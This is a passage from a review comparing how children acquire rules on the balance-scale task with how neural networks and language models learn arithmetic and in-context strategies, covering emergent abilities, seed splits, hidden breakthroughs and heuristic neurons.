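A child who is more sensitive to large differences than to small ones would produce the Maxwell pattern. Hysteresis, in which the child answers the same problem differently depending on which way the weights have been moving, is harder to explain that way. Jansen and van der Maas considered hysteresis sufficient evidence that the change is discontinuous.

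Of the 314 children, 26 showed a sudden jump, 11 showed the Maxwell pattern and only seven showed hysteresis. In a control series, where the weights changed shade but not position, there were nine sudden jumps and no hysteresis. Elsewhere in the study, scores clustered at the levels that Rule I and Rule II predict, with relatively few in between. A fifth sign, stronger clustering when each side carried five weights instead of one, did not appear.

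Seven children are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a single lucky answer can turn a Maxwell pattern into hysteresis. *Rule transition on the balance scale task* (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007) provides better evidence that a real change occurred during the test. Some of its 420 children took a similar series. Nearly half of those who started with Rule I moved to Rule II, whether or not they saw the correct answers. In a control condition without feedback, only 6 percent did. Across all conditions, 35 children moved from Rule I to Rule II, and 29 of them were still using Rule II two weeks later.

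The next step, from Rule II to Rule III, was much less stable. Twenty-three children made it, mostly after seeing that their answers were wrong, but 19 of them were back to Rule II after two weeks. Distance also seemed to matter to Rule II children before it affected their answers. They took unexpectedly long on problems with unequal weights, where Rule II doesn't require looking at the distances.

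Jansen and colleagues include discontinuous change among their criteria for ascribing a rule to a child, so they doubt that Rule III is a proper rule. If discontinuity is part of what "rule" means, Brown's premise is true by definition, and nothing a child acquires gradually can count as a rule. But this definition determines only what to call the child's method, not whether it works on problems the child has never seen, which is usually what people want to know when they ask whether a child has a rule.

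### A network that changes gradually

The network that Schapiro and McClelland published in 2009 contains no stored rules. It has 20 input units, one for each possible number of weights and each possible distance on either side. Two hidden units receive only the weight inputs, and two receive only the distance inputs. All four feed two output units, one for each side of the scale. The answer counts as "left" if the left output is above two-thirds, "right" if it is below one-third, and "balance" if it is anywhere in between.

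Schapiro and McClelland trained the network on all 625 problems possible with up to five weights and five pegs, plus nine extra copies of each problem with equal distances. As a result, distance was irrelevant in 71 percent of the training examples, and the network came to rely on weight first. Each example changed the connections only slightly.

A simplified version shows how such small changes can look like a change of rule. Suppose the left side should fall in a distance problem, and the left output is 1 / (1 + e^(−*kd*)), where *d* is the difference in distance and *k* is the influence of distance on the output. The answer changes from "balance" to "left" when *kd* passes about 0.69.

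| Influence of distance (*k*) | Output at *d* = 1 | *d* = 2 | *d* = 3 | *d* = 4 | Differences answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 3 and 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 2 to 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.96 | all |

The top row looks like Rule I, the bottom row looks like Rule II, and the rows in between give the Maxwell pattern. On a test where every difference is two, the score goes from zero to 100 percent between the third row and the fourth, although the outputs barely change. One test in the 2001 study consisted of six such problems, and the gap between low and high scores was especially clear on it.

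McClelland's original 1989 network had the same design. When Schapiro and McClelland put it through the children's test, it produced clustered scores and many Maxwell patterns, but no sudden jumps or hysteresis, because its connections stayed fixed during testing. They then added two things. One was random noise. The other was a way to adjust the network's attention to weight and distance after each answer, without feedback. For example, if the outputs were 0.83 and 0.21, the answer counted as "left", which corresponds to outputs of 1 and 0. The program then adjusted the strength of the weight and distance signals to bring the outputs closer to those values. The results from 30 such networks, each tested at 56 points in training, were close to the children's in several respects:

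| Pattern as the difference rose and fell | Children (%) | Network test sessions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Balance" throughout (Rule I) | 31.8 | 29.5 |
| Right throughout (Rule II) | 32.5 | 51.0 |
| Sudden jump | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| Hysteresis | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Maxwell pattern | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Other | 15.9 | 6.8 |
| Missing answers | 5.7 | – |

So the signs that Jansen and van der Maas took as evidence of a discontinuous change can come from a system that changes only gradually. The jumps were mostly small. In half of the children's sudden jumps, and nearly all of the networks', only the answer to the first problem, which had a difference of one, was wrong. A slight increase in attention to distance is enough to produce this pattern.

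The networks match the children less well on large changes. Eleven children made a sudden jump only when the difference reached four or five, but no network jumped at four, the largest difference in its version of the test. Schapiro and McClelland also compared scores before and after the series. Among children who started at the score Rule I predicts and then improved, 31 of 54 ended up between the Rule I and Rule II scores, and 20 landed exactly on the Rule II score. Among the networks, 58 of 65 ended up between the two scores, and 7 landed exactly on the Rule II score. Schapiro and McClelland allow that some children may use explicit rules, and these figures support that possibility.

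Intermediate scores don't prove a continuous process either, since a child who alternates between Rule I and Rule II would also get them. Schapiro and McClelland reply that anyone who proposes alternating rules must explain why a larger distance should trigger the better rule. A 2003 model by van Rijn and colleagues offers an explanation: a large enough difference in distance makes distance available to the model's rules, and the model then either uses it or doesn't. The model can produce all three switching patterns with explicit rules, though Schapiro and McClelland point out that nobody had compared how often each pattern occurs in the model and in the children's data.

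### How far the 2009 network answers its critics

Critics had already found several faults in earlier networks. Quinlan, van der Maas and Jansen (2007), in *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, trained networks with cascade-correlation, which adds hidden units during learning, and applied latent class analysis to their answers. The networks acquired some of the rules that people use, but they seemed unable to master torque and picked up rules that had never been seen in people. Jansen and colleagues added that such networks couldn't improve without feedback, whereas children can, and that McClelland's 1989 network had shown no sudden transitions.

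The 2009 network addresses the complaint about transitions fairly well. It also improves without feedback, but only within a test session. Schapiro and McClelland reset its attention at the start of each session, so its gains from the test don't carry over. Most of the children who moved to Rule II, by contrast, kept it for at least two weeks.

They left torque out. They think people who reliably get conflict problems right may well be multiplying explicitly, and so they concede that this kind of network may not explain Rule IV.

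The complaint about strange rules is unresolved. Schapiro and McClelland objected to latent class analysis and did not run it on the new network. Jansen and van der Maas had fitted separate classes before and after the series of distance problems, and by their estimates the share of children using Rule II fell from 39 to 32 percent. When Schapiro and McClelland applied the first set of classes to both tests, the share rose from 39 to 50 percent. This is a good reason to be careful with the method, but it doesn't show that children make all the errors the network makes.

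A fully trained network may answer every distance problem in its range correctly, as a child who follows Rule II would, but it would fail on a longer beam, where the child could still apply the rule. The network has a separate input unit for each number of weights and each peg, so what it learns about pegs one to five can't extend to a sixth. Like Hansen and colleagues' addition model, it is limited to the problems it was built for.

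### Groups on paper, degrees on screen

Hofman and colleagues tested the continuous view on children directly, with a model in which each child weighs up the two quantities:

score = *α* × (difference in weight) + (1 − *α*) × (difference in distance).

Both differences are calculated as left minus right. A score well above zero means "left", one well below zero means "right", and one close to zero means "balance". In the earlier problem, with one weight on the fifth peg against two on the third, the differences are −1 and 2, so the score is 2 − 3*α*. If *α* is 1, the child attends only to weight and correctly says "right". If *α* is 0.5, the child is in effect adding weight and distance, and wrongly says "left". A child whose *α* moved gradually between these values would change answers around *α* = 2/3.

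If children differ only by degrees, their values of *α* should have a single peak. But in the paper-and-pencil answers from the 2002 study, *α* was 1 for 36 percent of the participants, meaning that they ignored distance on conflict problems, and most of the others were spread around 0.5. A latent class model with distinct rules also fitted these answers better than one in which the size of the torque difference affected the answers.

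Children who played an online balance-scale game with a 20-second time limit, immediate feedback and rewards for speed answered differently. Only 4 percent of them ignored distance, none of the classes clearly matched Siegler's rules, and the model that allowed for torque differences fitted better. On most types of problem, at least some of the children did better when the torques were further apart.

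The same task gave evidence of distinct rules under one set of conditions and of graded judgement under another. Hofman and colleagues suspect that the conditions changed how children solved the problems. But the online players were also generally younger, and those who had played before the study began had already answered about 800 problems on average, so the comparison can't separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of feedback, age and practice.

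## Training experiments that look for sudden changes inside smooth curves

Researchers studying a neural network, unlike those studying a child, can save a checkpoint every few steps, retrain the same network from hundreds of seeds, and read the probability it gives to every possible answer. Several teams have used these methods to look for sudden changes that a smooth accuracy curve would hide. Much of this work grew out of a dispute about curves in which accuracy seemed to jump.

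### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of tasks on which smaller language models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called an ability "emergent" if only larger models have it. On a test that mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and versions of Google's LaMDA until they reached 68 billion. Extending the curve from the smaller models would not have predicted either jump.

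Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparent jumps in ability to the scoring. Exact-match scoring can turn steady gains in accuracy on each digit into a jump in accuracy on whole answers, and multiple-choice scoring can do something similar. On a question with two options, a model that raises its probability for the right one from 48 to 52 percent goes from wrong to right. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.27 to 0.23.

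"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of score, using GPT-3 models of several sizes on two arithmetic tasks. When the same answers were scored by how many digits needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test problems, even the smallest models had exact-match accuracy above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple choice. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score.

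Wei's team had already warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains. On six of their tasks, the loss improved even among small models whose accuracy stayed near chance. Wei later argued, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic objected that some jumps remain even under continuous scores. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) supported that objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, finding that some abilities appeared only once a model's training loss fell below a threshold, whether or not the score was continuous. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed equally well if they had been trained on the same text.

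Neither side's curves show whether a model has a rule. Most of them, like the MathGLM scores, compare separately trained models, and accuracy could rise either because models have more heuristics or because they make fewer mistakes in applying a rule.

### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Curves of accuracy against model size usually come from a single training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead trained 200 copies of a small model at each size, changing only the random seed. The copies learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer from the units digit upwards and using markers to track position. The researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the copies split into two groups, one that mostly failed on the longer numbers and one that did much better.

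As the models got larger, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers, where every failed run scores 0 and every successful run scores 80 percent.

| Model size | Successful runs (%) | Average accuracy (%) | Most common accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 10 | 8 | 0 |
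| 2 | 30 | 24 | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | 36 | 0 |
| 4 | 55 | 44 | 80 |
| 5 | 70 | 56 | 80 |
| 6 (largest) | 90 | 72 | 80 |

The average accuracy at the fourth size is 44 percent, but no individual model scores near that. A researcher who trained only one model at each size would have about a 40 percent chance of seeing a single clean jump, at a size that depended partly on luck. Most of the rest of the time, accuracy would go up, down and up again as size increased.

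The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the loss on the worst digit of each answer, so exact-match scoring did not cause the split. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, likewise concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but leave others, including splits between seeds.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that each model "firmly" either knows a concept or doesn't, but their addition results don't divide that cleanly. They counted a run as successful if it got at least 20 percent of the 40-digit sums right, and the average score among successful runs also rose gradually with model size. A model with a general method would score about 20 percent if it got 4 percent of digits wrong, so a low-scoring model in this group may or may not have learned a rule.

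In another experiment, the researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and reset its final layers at random in 80 different ways. They retrained each copy on news articles mixed with 10 percent questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. One group of copies scored near zero on the exam and the other scored 25 percent or more. Guessing among the four options would also give 25 percent. The groups differed mainly in whether the model had relearned to answer with one of those options. This change is discrete, but the model has relearned an answer format, not a rule for answering the questions.

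A discrete change can also lead to the wrong method. Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?" The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front. A heuristic that moves the first auxiliary gives the same result here, but it would turn "My unicorn that doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn that sing does move?" All the questions in the training data fitted both the rule and the heuristic.

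On sentences where the rule and the heuristic give different answers, most of the six-layer models always followed the rule and scored 100 percent, while some always followed the heuristic and scored 0. Most three-layer models scored around 70 percent, so their average, unlike that of the six-layer models, described individual models. The averages for the two sizes could be similar, and only the scores from separate runs would show the difference.

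### Splitting one smooth loss into parts

Retraining shows how runs differ, but the loss can also fall smoothly within a single run while parts of it fall suddenly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method for finding those parts. It treats each training step as a movement through the space of possible parameter values, and a direction in that space is a fixed combination of changes to the parameters. The method works like this:

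1. Save checkpoints throughout training. At regular intervals, find the direction in which the loss bends most sharply, at right angles to the directions already found.
2. For each token the model has to predict, estimate how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement in each direction.
3. Add up those changes to get a separate loss curve for each token in each direction. Discard directions in which the average loss didn't fall, and tokens whose loss rose in a given direction.
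4. In each direction, group the tokens whose curves have similar shapes, and look for what those tokens have in common.

The estimate in the second step is

change in loss ≈ *gm* + ½*hm*²,

where *m* is the distance moved in that direction, *g* is the slope of the loss and *h* is its curvature. Suppose, ignoring curvature, that the parameters move 0.1 in a direction with a slope of −2 and 0.15 in another with a slope of 1. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.20 and the second raises it by 0.15. The total loss falls by only 0.05, so the ordinary curve barely registers a fairly large change in each direction.

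Kangaslahti and colleagues tried this on a three-layer model with 9 million parameters as it learned to add two three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 answer digits in 50 directions. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by place, such as units or tens, but not by whether they involved a carry. Carries made up at most 51 percent of any group, roughly what chance would give. With the new method, carries made up 97 percent of one group.

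They also looked for changes after step 1,000, when the overall loss had flattened. By their definition, 35.5 percent of the new groups had a "hidden breakthrough" in that period, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. But the definition is based only on when a curve accelerates most, with no minimum size, and even a gentle curve has such a moment. The figure therefore shows that many components changed late, but not that they changed suddenly. The plotted curves are better evidence of sudden change, because some components drop sharply.

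The method again found sharp drops in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Many of the token groups had a simple grammatical description, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth because changes in other directions offset the drops. A component can therefore change suddenly without a sudden change in how well the model predicts those words.

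Kangaslahti and colleagues infer from a breakthrough that a model "either knows the concept or doesn't know it, with little middle ground". The addition experiment doesn't support a claim this strong. The carry group shows that the model's parameters changed in a way that helped with many carries at once. But the model saw only three-digit sums, so it might have learned a general way to carry or one that works only for those few digit places.

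### Conflicting accounts of how models learn to add

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer networks to add four numbers below 1,000 and measured the error on each digit throughout training. The networks learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units, even when they had to write the units digit first. The researchers found the same pattern in sums of two numbers and in a pretrained model with a billion parameters. Children learn to work in the opposite direction, because each column's carry affects the next column to the left.

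Their explanation is that the network first learns simple correlations in the data. If the other digits in the units column are random, a 7 in that column doesn't help predict the units digit of the total. But a number that begins with 9 makes a high thousands digit more likely. The lower digits become easier to learn once the network has some information about carries. For example, if a column contains a 7 and one other digit and produces no carry, its sum must be 7, 8 or 9.

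To test this, they replaced the thousands digit of every training answer with a random digit. The networks then failed to learn any of the lower digits. In another experiment, they trained networks on correct answers written units first but ignored errors on the thousands digit. The error on every other digit stayed near 90 percent, the level of guessing. Randomising the units digit did not stop networks from learning the higher digits. When networks wrote their answers in the normal order, randomising the hundreds digit slowed the learning of the tens and units by a factor of about five but did not prevent it.

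*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* reports nearly the opposite order for addition. In its one-layer network, trained to add two five-digit numbers, loss fell much faster on the units digit than on any other. The network learned to add pairs of digits before it learned to use a carry, and it had the most trouble with carries that cause further carries. The paper interprets this as human-like learning, in which simple subtasks come before complex ones.

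Both papers found that networks multiplying a long number by a single digit learn the two ends of the answer before the middle. Their disagreement about addition probably doesn't come from the number of addends, because *Shattered Compositionality* also tested sums of two numbers. It may come from the design of the networks, although neither paper repeated the other's experiment. Architecture can affect the order in which digits are learned, because in one *Shattered Compositionality* variant, which processes the preceding text differently, the units digit eventually overtook the tens.

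They also measure simplicity differently. The units digit is simple for a person because it needs no carry, but it is hard to learn from correlations because every digit in the column matters. A network could follow either order and learn a general method or one that works only for numbers of the length it was trained on.

The order in which the networks in *Shattered Compositionality* learned the digits suggests that learning the thousands digit was more like acquiring a rough estimate than learning one step of column addition. Their answers tended to be close to the correct total even when the lower digits were often wrong.

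### A sudden heuristic and a gradual rule

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a task based on mathematical groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the set, such as adding hours on a clock. Each training sequence contains up to 200 facts like *ab* = *c*, and the network has to work out the answer to a new combination from the facts before it. It can't memorise what the letters mean, because they stand for different things in different sequences.

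The researchers built separate tests for several ways of doing this. After training, they gave the network 50 facts followed by a question that one of these methods could answer:

| Skill | How it developed | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer to *ab* from an earlier *ab* | suddenly | 100 |
| Copying the answer to *ab* from an earlier *ba* | suddenly, after exact copying | 98 |
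| Recognising the identity, which leaves other members unchanged | gradually | 99 |
| Eliminating answers that earlier facts rule out | gradually | 97 |
| Chaining several facts together | last and only partly | 60 |

The skills came in the same order across seeds, but the ones that arrived suddenly were not the most general. Copying from *ba* is a heuristic, because it works for adding hours on a clock but not in groups where order matters. For example, turning a square and then flipping it can give a different result from flipping it first. More than 97 percent of the time, the part of the network responsible for copying promoted the answer it had found, even when that answer was wrong.

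The rule for recognising the identity, by contrast, holds in every group. If an earlier fact is *dc* = *c*, then *d* is the identity and *dp* must be *p*. So this network learned a heuristic suddenly and a rule gradually, the opposite of what we would expect from Brown's premise.

The researchers' analysis of the finished network suggests why it took time to learn to recognize the identity. One part of the network promotes both letters in the question as possible answers, and another suppresses the letter that stands for the identity. The first part developed early and produced accuracy of around 50 percent on identity questions. Accuracy then improved steadily as the network learned to suppress the identity letter.

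Whether a rise counts as sudden also depends on what researchers measure. Todd and colleagues describe an abrupt rise in accuracy on questions that copying can't answer. But recognising the identity and eliminating answers can together solve about two-thirds of those questions, and both abilities improved gradually.

### Sudden steps towards an incomplete rule

Some accuracy curves have visible steps, each of which can correspond to a whole class of problems. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained 56 small models on a calculation from the Collatz problem, a puzzle about whole numbers. The calculation starts with an odd number *n* and repeatedly replaces it with (3*n* + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halves the result until it is odd again. Starting from 7, the first part gives 11, 17 and 26, and a single halving gives 13.

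Each model read and wrote numbers in a different base, from 2 to 57, and trained on about 300 million examples with starting numbers up to a trillion. The test numbers were almost all new. Accuracy rose in jumps, and models using different bases paused at the same levels. Charton and Narayanan traced these levels to the number of times each part of the calculation has to repeat. Among odd numbers, a fraction 1/2^(*a* + *b*) need *a* repetitions of the first part and *b* halvings, which gives:

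| Approximate accuracy level (%) | New cases mastered, as (repetitions, halvings) | All cases mastered so far (% of odd numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | (1, 1) | 25 |
| 37 | (2, 1) | 37.5 |
| 55 | (1, 2) and (3, 1) | 56.25 |
| 71 | (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) | 71.875 |

A model got more than 95 percent of the answers right in the classes it had mastered and less than 1 percent in the others. The formula also implies that the visible steps shrink. Mastering a case that needs ten operations in total adds only about 0.1 percentage points to accuracy, so the curve would look smooth near the top even if the model mastered every new case suddenly.

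The wrong answers show that the models had learned more than a list of separate cases. In odd bases, about 70 percent of errors were the right answer multiplied by a small power of two, such as two or four, because the model had carried out the calculation but stopped halving too soon. The model using base 27, for example, could handle one repetition followed by up to three halvings, and treated longer cases as if they needed three. Starting from 53, the first part of the calculation gives 80, and four halvings give the correct answer, 5, but the model's method would stop after three, at 10.

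A model that mastered a class had learned a method that worked on nearly all new numbers of that kind, at least within the range tested, but it had not learned the full rule, which repeats each part as many times as necessary. Even the best models, with 99.7 percent accuracy, had such limits. The one using base 24 always failed when the first part needed 11 or more repetitions, but fewer than one odd number in a thousand needs that many.

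## Training experiments on competing strategies and on models that never find the rule

Some networks in training show something close to Siegler's overlapping waves. Researchers detect this by working out in advance which answers each strategy would produce, then comparing them with the network's answers at each checkpoint. Most of the experiments involve in-context learning, where a trained network infers a task from examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed.

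### A weighted mix of two strategies

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on three such tasks. In the simplest, the network receives the colours of balls drawn from an urn, each put back before the next draw, and outputs a probability for each possible colour of the next ball. All the training sequences come from a fixed collection of urns.

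There are two good ways to predict the next ball's colour. The memorising strategy works out which urn in the collection the balls probably came from and predicts from that urn's proportions, so it works only for urns like those in the collection. The generalising strategy just counts the colours drawn so far. Counting works for any urn, which makes it a rule in the sense used here.

Say the collection has two urns, one with 80 percent red balls and one with 20 percent, and seven of the first ten balls are red. The memorising strategy settles on the first urn and gives red a probability of 0.80. The generalising strategy adds one to the count of each colour, so that it never rules out a colour it hasn't seen, and gives red 8/12, or 0.67. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the network's own prediction as

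*w* × (memorising prediction) + (1 − *w*) × (generalising prediction).

If *w* is 0.3, the network would give red a probability of 0.71. The calculation uses the same mixture formula as children's accuracy, with *w* as the memorising strategy's share. But a child normally uses one strategy per problem, whereas this network blends two in every prediction.

The weight depends on the amount of training and the number of urns:

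*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*η*)), where *η* = *γN*^(1 − *α*) × Δ*L* − *C*.

Here *N* is the number of training steps, and Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is on the training data. *C* is a penalty for the memorising strategy's greater complexity, since that strategy has to store every urn. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing a program for each strategy together with its data. They then fitted *α*, *γ* and a third parameter, *β*, to the network's outputs, where *β* sets how heavily complexity counts in *C*.

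With invented values (*α* = 0.5, *γ*Δ*L* = 0.04 and *C* = 4), the shares would change like this:

| Training steps | *η* | Memorising share (%) | Generalising share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | −3 | 5 | 95 |
| 2,500 | −2 | 12 | 88 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 22,500 | 2 | 88 | 12 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 98 | 2 |

The network starts with the rule, which is the simpler strategy, and gradually loses it as evidence accumulates that memorising predicts the training urns better. If more urns doubled *C* to 8, the two strategies would be evenly matched at 40,000 steps instead of 10,000. Anyone who tested the network only on its training urns would see steady improvement and miss that it was getting worse on new ones.

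On a scale where 1 is perfect, the formula's average fit was 0.97 for both the urns and a line-fitting task, and 0.92 for a classification task, although each task used a different measure of fit. The formula also predicted outputs under conditions the researchers hadn't used to fit it. That is impressive for three parameters, but the researchers had chosen tasks where two strategies were enough and had written down both strategies themselves. A good match to the outputs also doesn't show that the network contains two separate mechanisms, because one mechanism that slowly changed from counting to memorising could produce the same outputs.

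### Strategy changes behind a smooth loss

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) had earlier used the same approach with four strategies in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. They trained networks on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. A network could identify which training chain had produced a sequence, or estimate the probabilities from the sequence alone. Either way, it could use the frequencies of single states or of pairs of neighbouring states. A weighted mix of the four strategies matched the networks' predictions almost perfectly.

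In one run, the loss on familiar chains fell smoothly while the weights shifted from one strategy to another. The most general strategy, estimating probabilities from pairs, barely affected performance on familiar chains when it appeared, but it greatly improved performance on new ones. The smooth curve therefore did not show when the model acquired a complete method that works on any chain, whereas the sharp components that Kangaslahti and colleagues found inside a smooth loss had not been matched to any known method.

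In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied the same task and found plateaus in the training loss close to the levels that particular strategies would produce. Whether a network moved between strategies suddenly or gradually depended on the strategies. Networks trained on many chains jumped from counting single states to counting pairs. Those trained on few chains first identified the chain from single states and then gradually came to use pairs. Those trained on an intermediate number abruptly acquired the general pair-counting strategy and later gradually shifted to memorising.

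They also looked for separate mechanisms inside the network. They cut connections between components one at a time, replacing the information each carried with an average, and measured how much the predictions changed. In a network that counted pairs, the first layer retrieved the previous state, and the second layer found earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieved what had followed them. In a network that memorised using pairs, the first layer did much the same, but the second pooled information from the whole sequence to identify the chain. So on this task, the strategies correspond to different mechanisms that partly overlap.

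### A strategy that helps its rival

One strategy can help another develop when they share parts of the network. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two labelled images and then a third for the network to label. The third image always showed the same character as one of the first two, and each character kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore copy the label next to the matching image or use the label it had memorised for that character.

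Copying a label from the sequence and recalling it from memory both give the right answer on every training sequence, so accuracy during training can't distinguish the two strategies. Singh and colleagues tested which one the network used by swapping labels. If character X had label 24 in training and Y had label 25, the test showed X with 25 and Y with 24, then asked for X's label. Copying gives 25 and memory gives 24. Copying dominated early in training, the two strategies then became evenly balanced, and by the end the network almost always answered from memory. They coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

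To find out what had changed inside the network, the researchers replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training. Apart from an initial period, the networks behaved almost as before. Copying and memory therefore used nearly the same second layer, and changes in the first layer caused the switch between them.

They then trained a network on sequences where the labels kept changing, so that only copying could work. It learned very slowly from scratch, but learned to copy quickly when given the second layer of a finished network that answered from memory. They repeated this with second layers taken at different points in the training of a network that saw only sequences copying couldn't solve. Layers taken between roughly 10 million and 32 million sequences also helped, but earlier and later ones did not. So while the memory strategy is still developing,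 it produces a part that copying needs, but it later displaces copying.

By contrast, in Siegler's strategy choice theory and in Rahman and Shrager's network based on it, counting helps the recall that later replaces it.

### Where the comparison with children fails

Siegler could ask a child how she got 9, but these networks produce only labels or probabilities, so researchers have to think of the possible strategies beforehand and may miss one. Singh and colleagues were surprised to find that their networks' memory strategy was a hybrid that also needed the correct label to appear somewhere in the sequence. They discovered this because the networks did little better than chance when the label was missing.

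A network can also lose a strategy more completely than a child usually does. A child who normally recalls sums can still count when memory fails, and the German second-graders soon returned to the subtraction shortcut they had dropped. In Singh and colleagues' standard runs, the network's ability to copy new labels faded, and it didn't fall back on copying when the labels contradicted its memory. Copying did persist when the matching image was an exact duplicate instead of another drawing of the same character. Even so, a network may pass a test for a rule midway through training and fail it at the end, so failing the final test doesn't show that it never had the rule.

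Researchers can alter the inside of a network and see how its answers change, which they can't do with a child. Such experiments have produced the best evidence that some models improve without ever finding a rule.

### Heuristics that accumulate in language models

Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic in four language models that had trained on ordinary text. They used activation patching, which works like this:

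1. Run the model on one problem, such as 21 + 17, and record the activations, the numbers that its components produce.
2. Run it on another, such as 226 − 68, but replace one component's activation with the recorded one.
3. Check whether the probabilities of the two answers change. A large change means that the component matters.

In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 percent of the layer's neurons, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. One of them responded strongly to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the probability of answers in that range. Others responded to properties such as the answer's remainder when divided by a certain number. On a problem such as 226 − 68, each of these neurons pushes the model only slightly towards the right answer, 158, but their combined effect is usually enough to produce it.

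The team then switched off all the neurons that implemented one type of heuristic. Accuracy on problems the heuristic applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Switching off the neurons expected to matter for a particular problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of other heuristic neurons. The classification had therefore picked out neurons that the model used, not only ones that happened to be active.

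The researchers followed the heuristics through training in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released its checkpoints. They examined checkpoints from step 23,000 to step 143,000, about 10,000 steps apart. The proportion of the final heuristic neurons already in place rose gradually. At each checkpoint, these neurons accounted for an average of 79 percent of what all the heuristics contributed. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every checkpoint, so the researchers found no sign of a rival algorithm that the heuristics later replaced.

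This is good evidence that Pythia's arithmetic improved through heuristics, at least from step 23,000. That step was the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, so the study doesn't show what happened while the model was becoming competent. The knockout test could also miss an algorithm that shared neurons with the heuristics, just as copying and memory shared a layer in Singh and colleagues' networks. The models also process numbers up to at least several hundred as single tokens, which makes column addition hard to learn. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that process one digit at a time might work differently.

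### Later evidence from inside language models

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found more structure than unrelated heuristics would suggest. They looked for neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one column of a sum, such as the units, then copied those neurons' activations from one sum into another. For example, the correct answer to 347 + 231 is 578. If the activations of the units neurons are copied in from 261 + 512 = 773, the model should answer 573, with only the units digit changed.

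In Llama 3 8B, this changed only the target digit in 51 percent of additions for the units, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. In the much larger Llama 3 70B, the rates were only 15 to 34 percent. Gemma 2 9B, which does read numbers one digit at a time, showed the same kind of separation between digits.

Handling each column separately is part of the rule for addition, but the rule also includes carrying. The main experiments used only sums without carries, although Baeumel and colleagues report that sums with carries use the same mechanisms. A column has only 100 possible pairs of digits, so a model could add each column by heuristics or recall. A child doing column addition also recalls single-digit sums, but the child's method is a rule because it connects the columns and works for any number of them. These experiments, on three-digit numbers, don't test whether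 a model's method does both.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether three Llama models used the same heuristic neurons for equations, word problems and Python code. All three formats shared a compact set of neurons, which implemented the same kinds of heuristic in each. Sometimes a model solved a problem in one format but failed on the same numbers in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected most of these errors, including more than 97 percent of those in addition and subtraction.

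So a model can fail on one wording of a problem even though it has the neurons to solve it. But the copied neurons are in the later layers, where the answer is already forming, and the successful run used the same numbers, so the transplant may have partly just copied over the finished answer. It shows that the formats share a final stage, but not what went wrong earlier in the failed run.

### Stuck on multiplication

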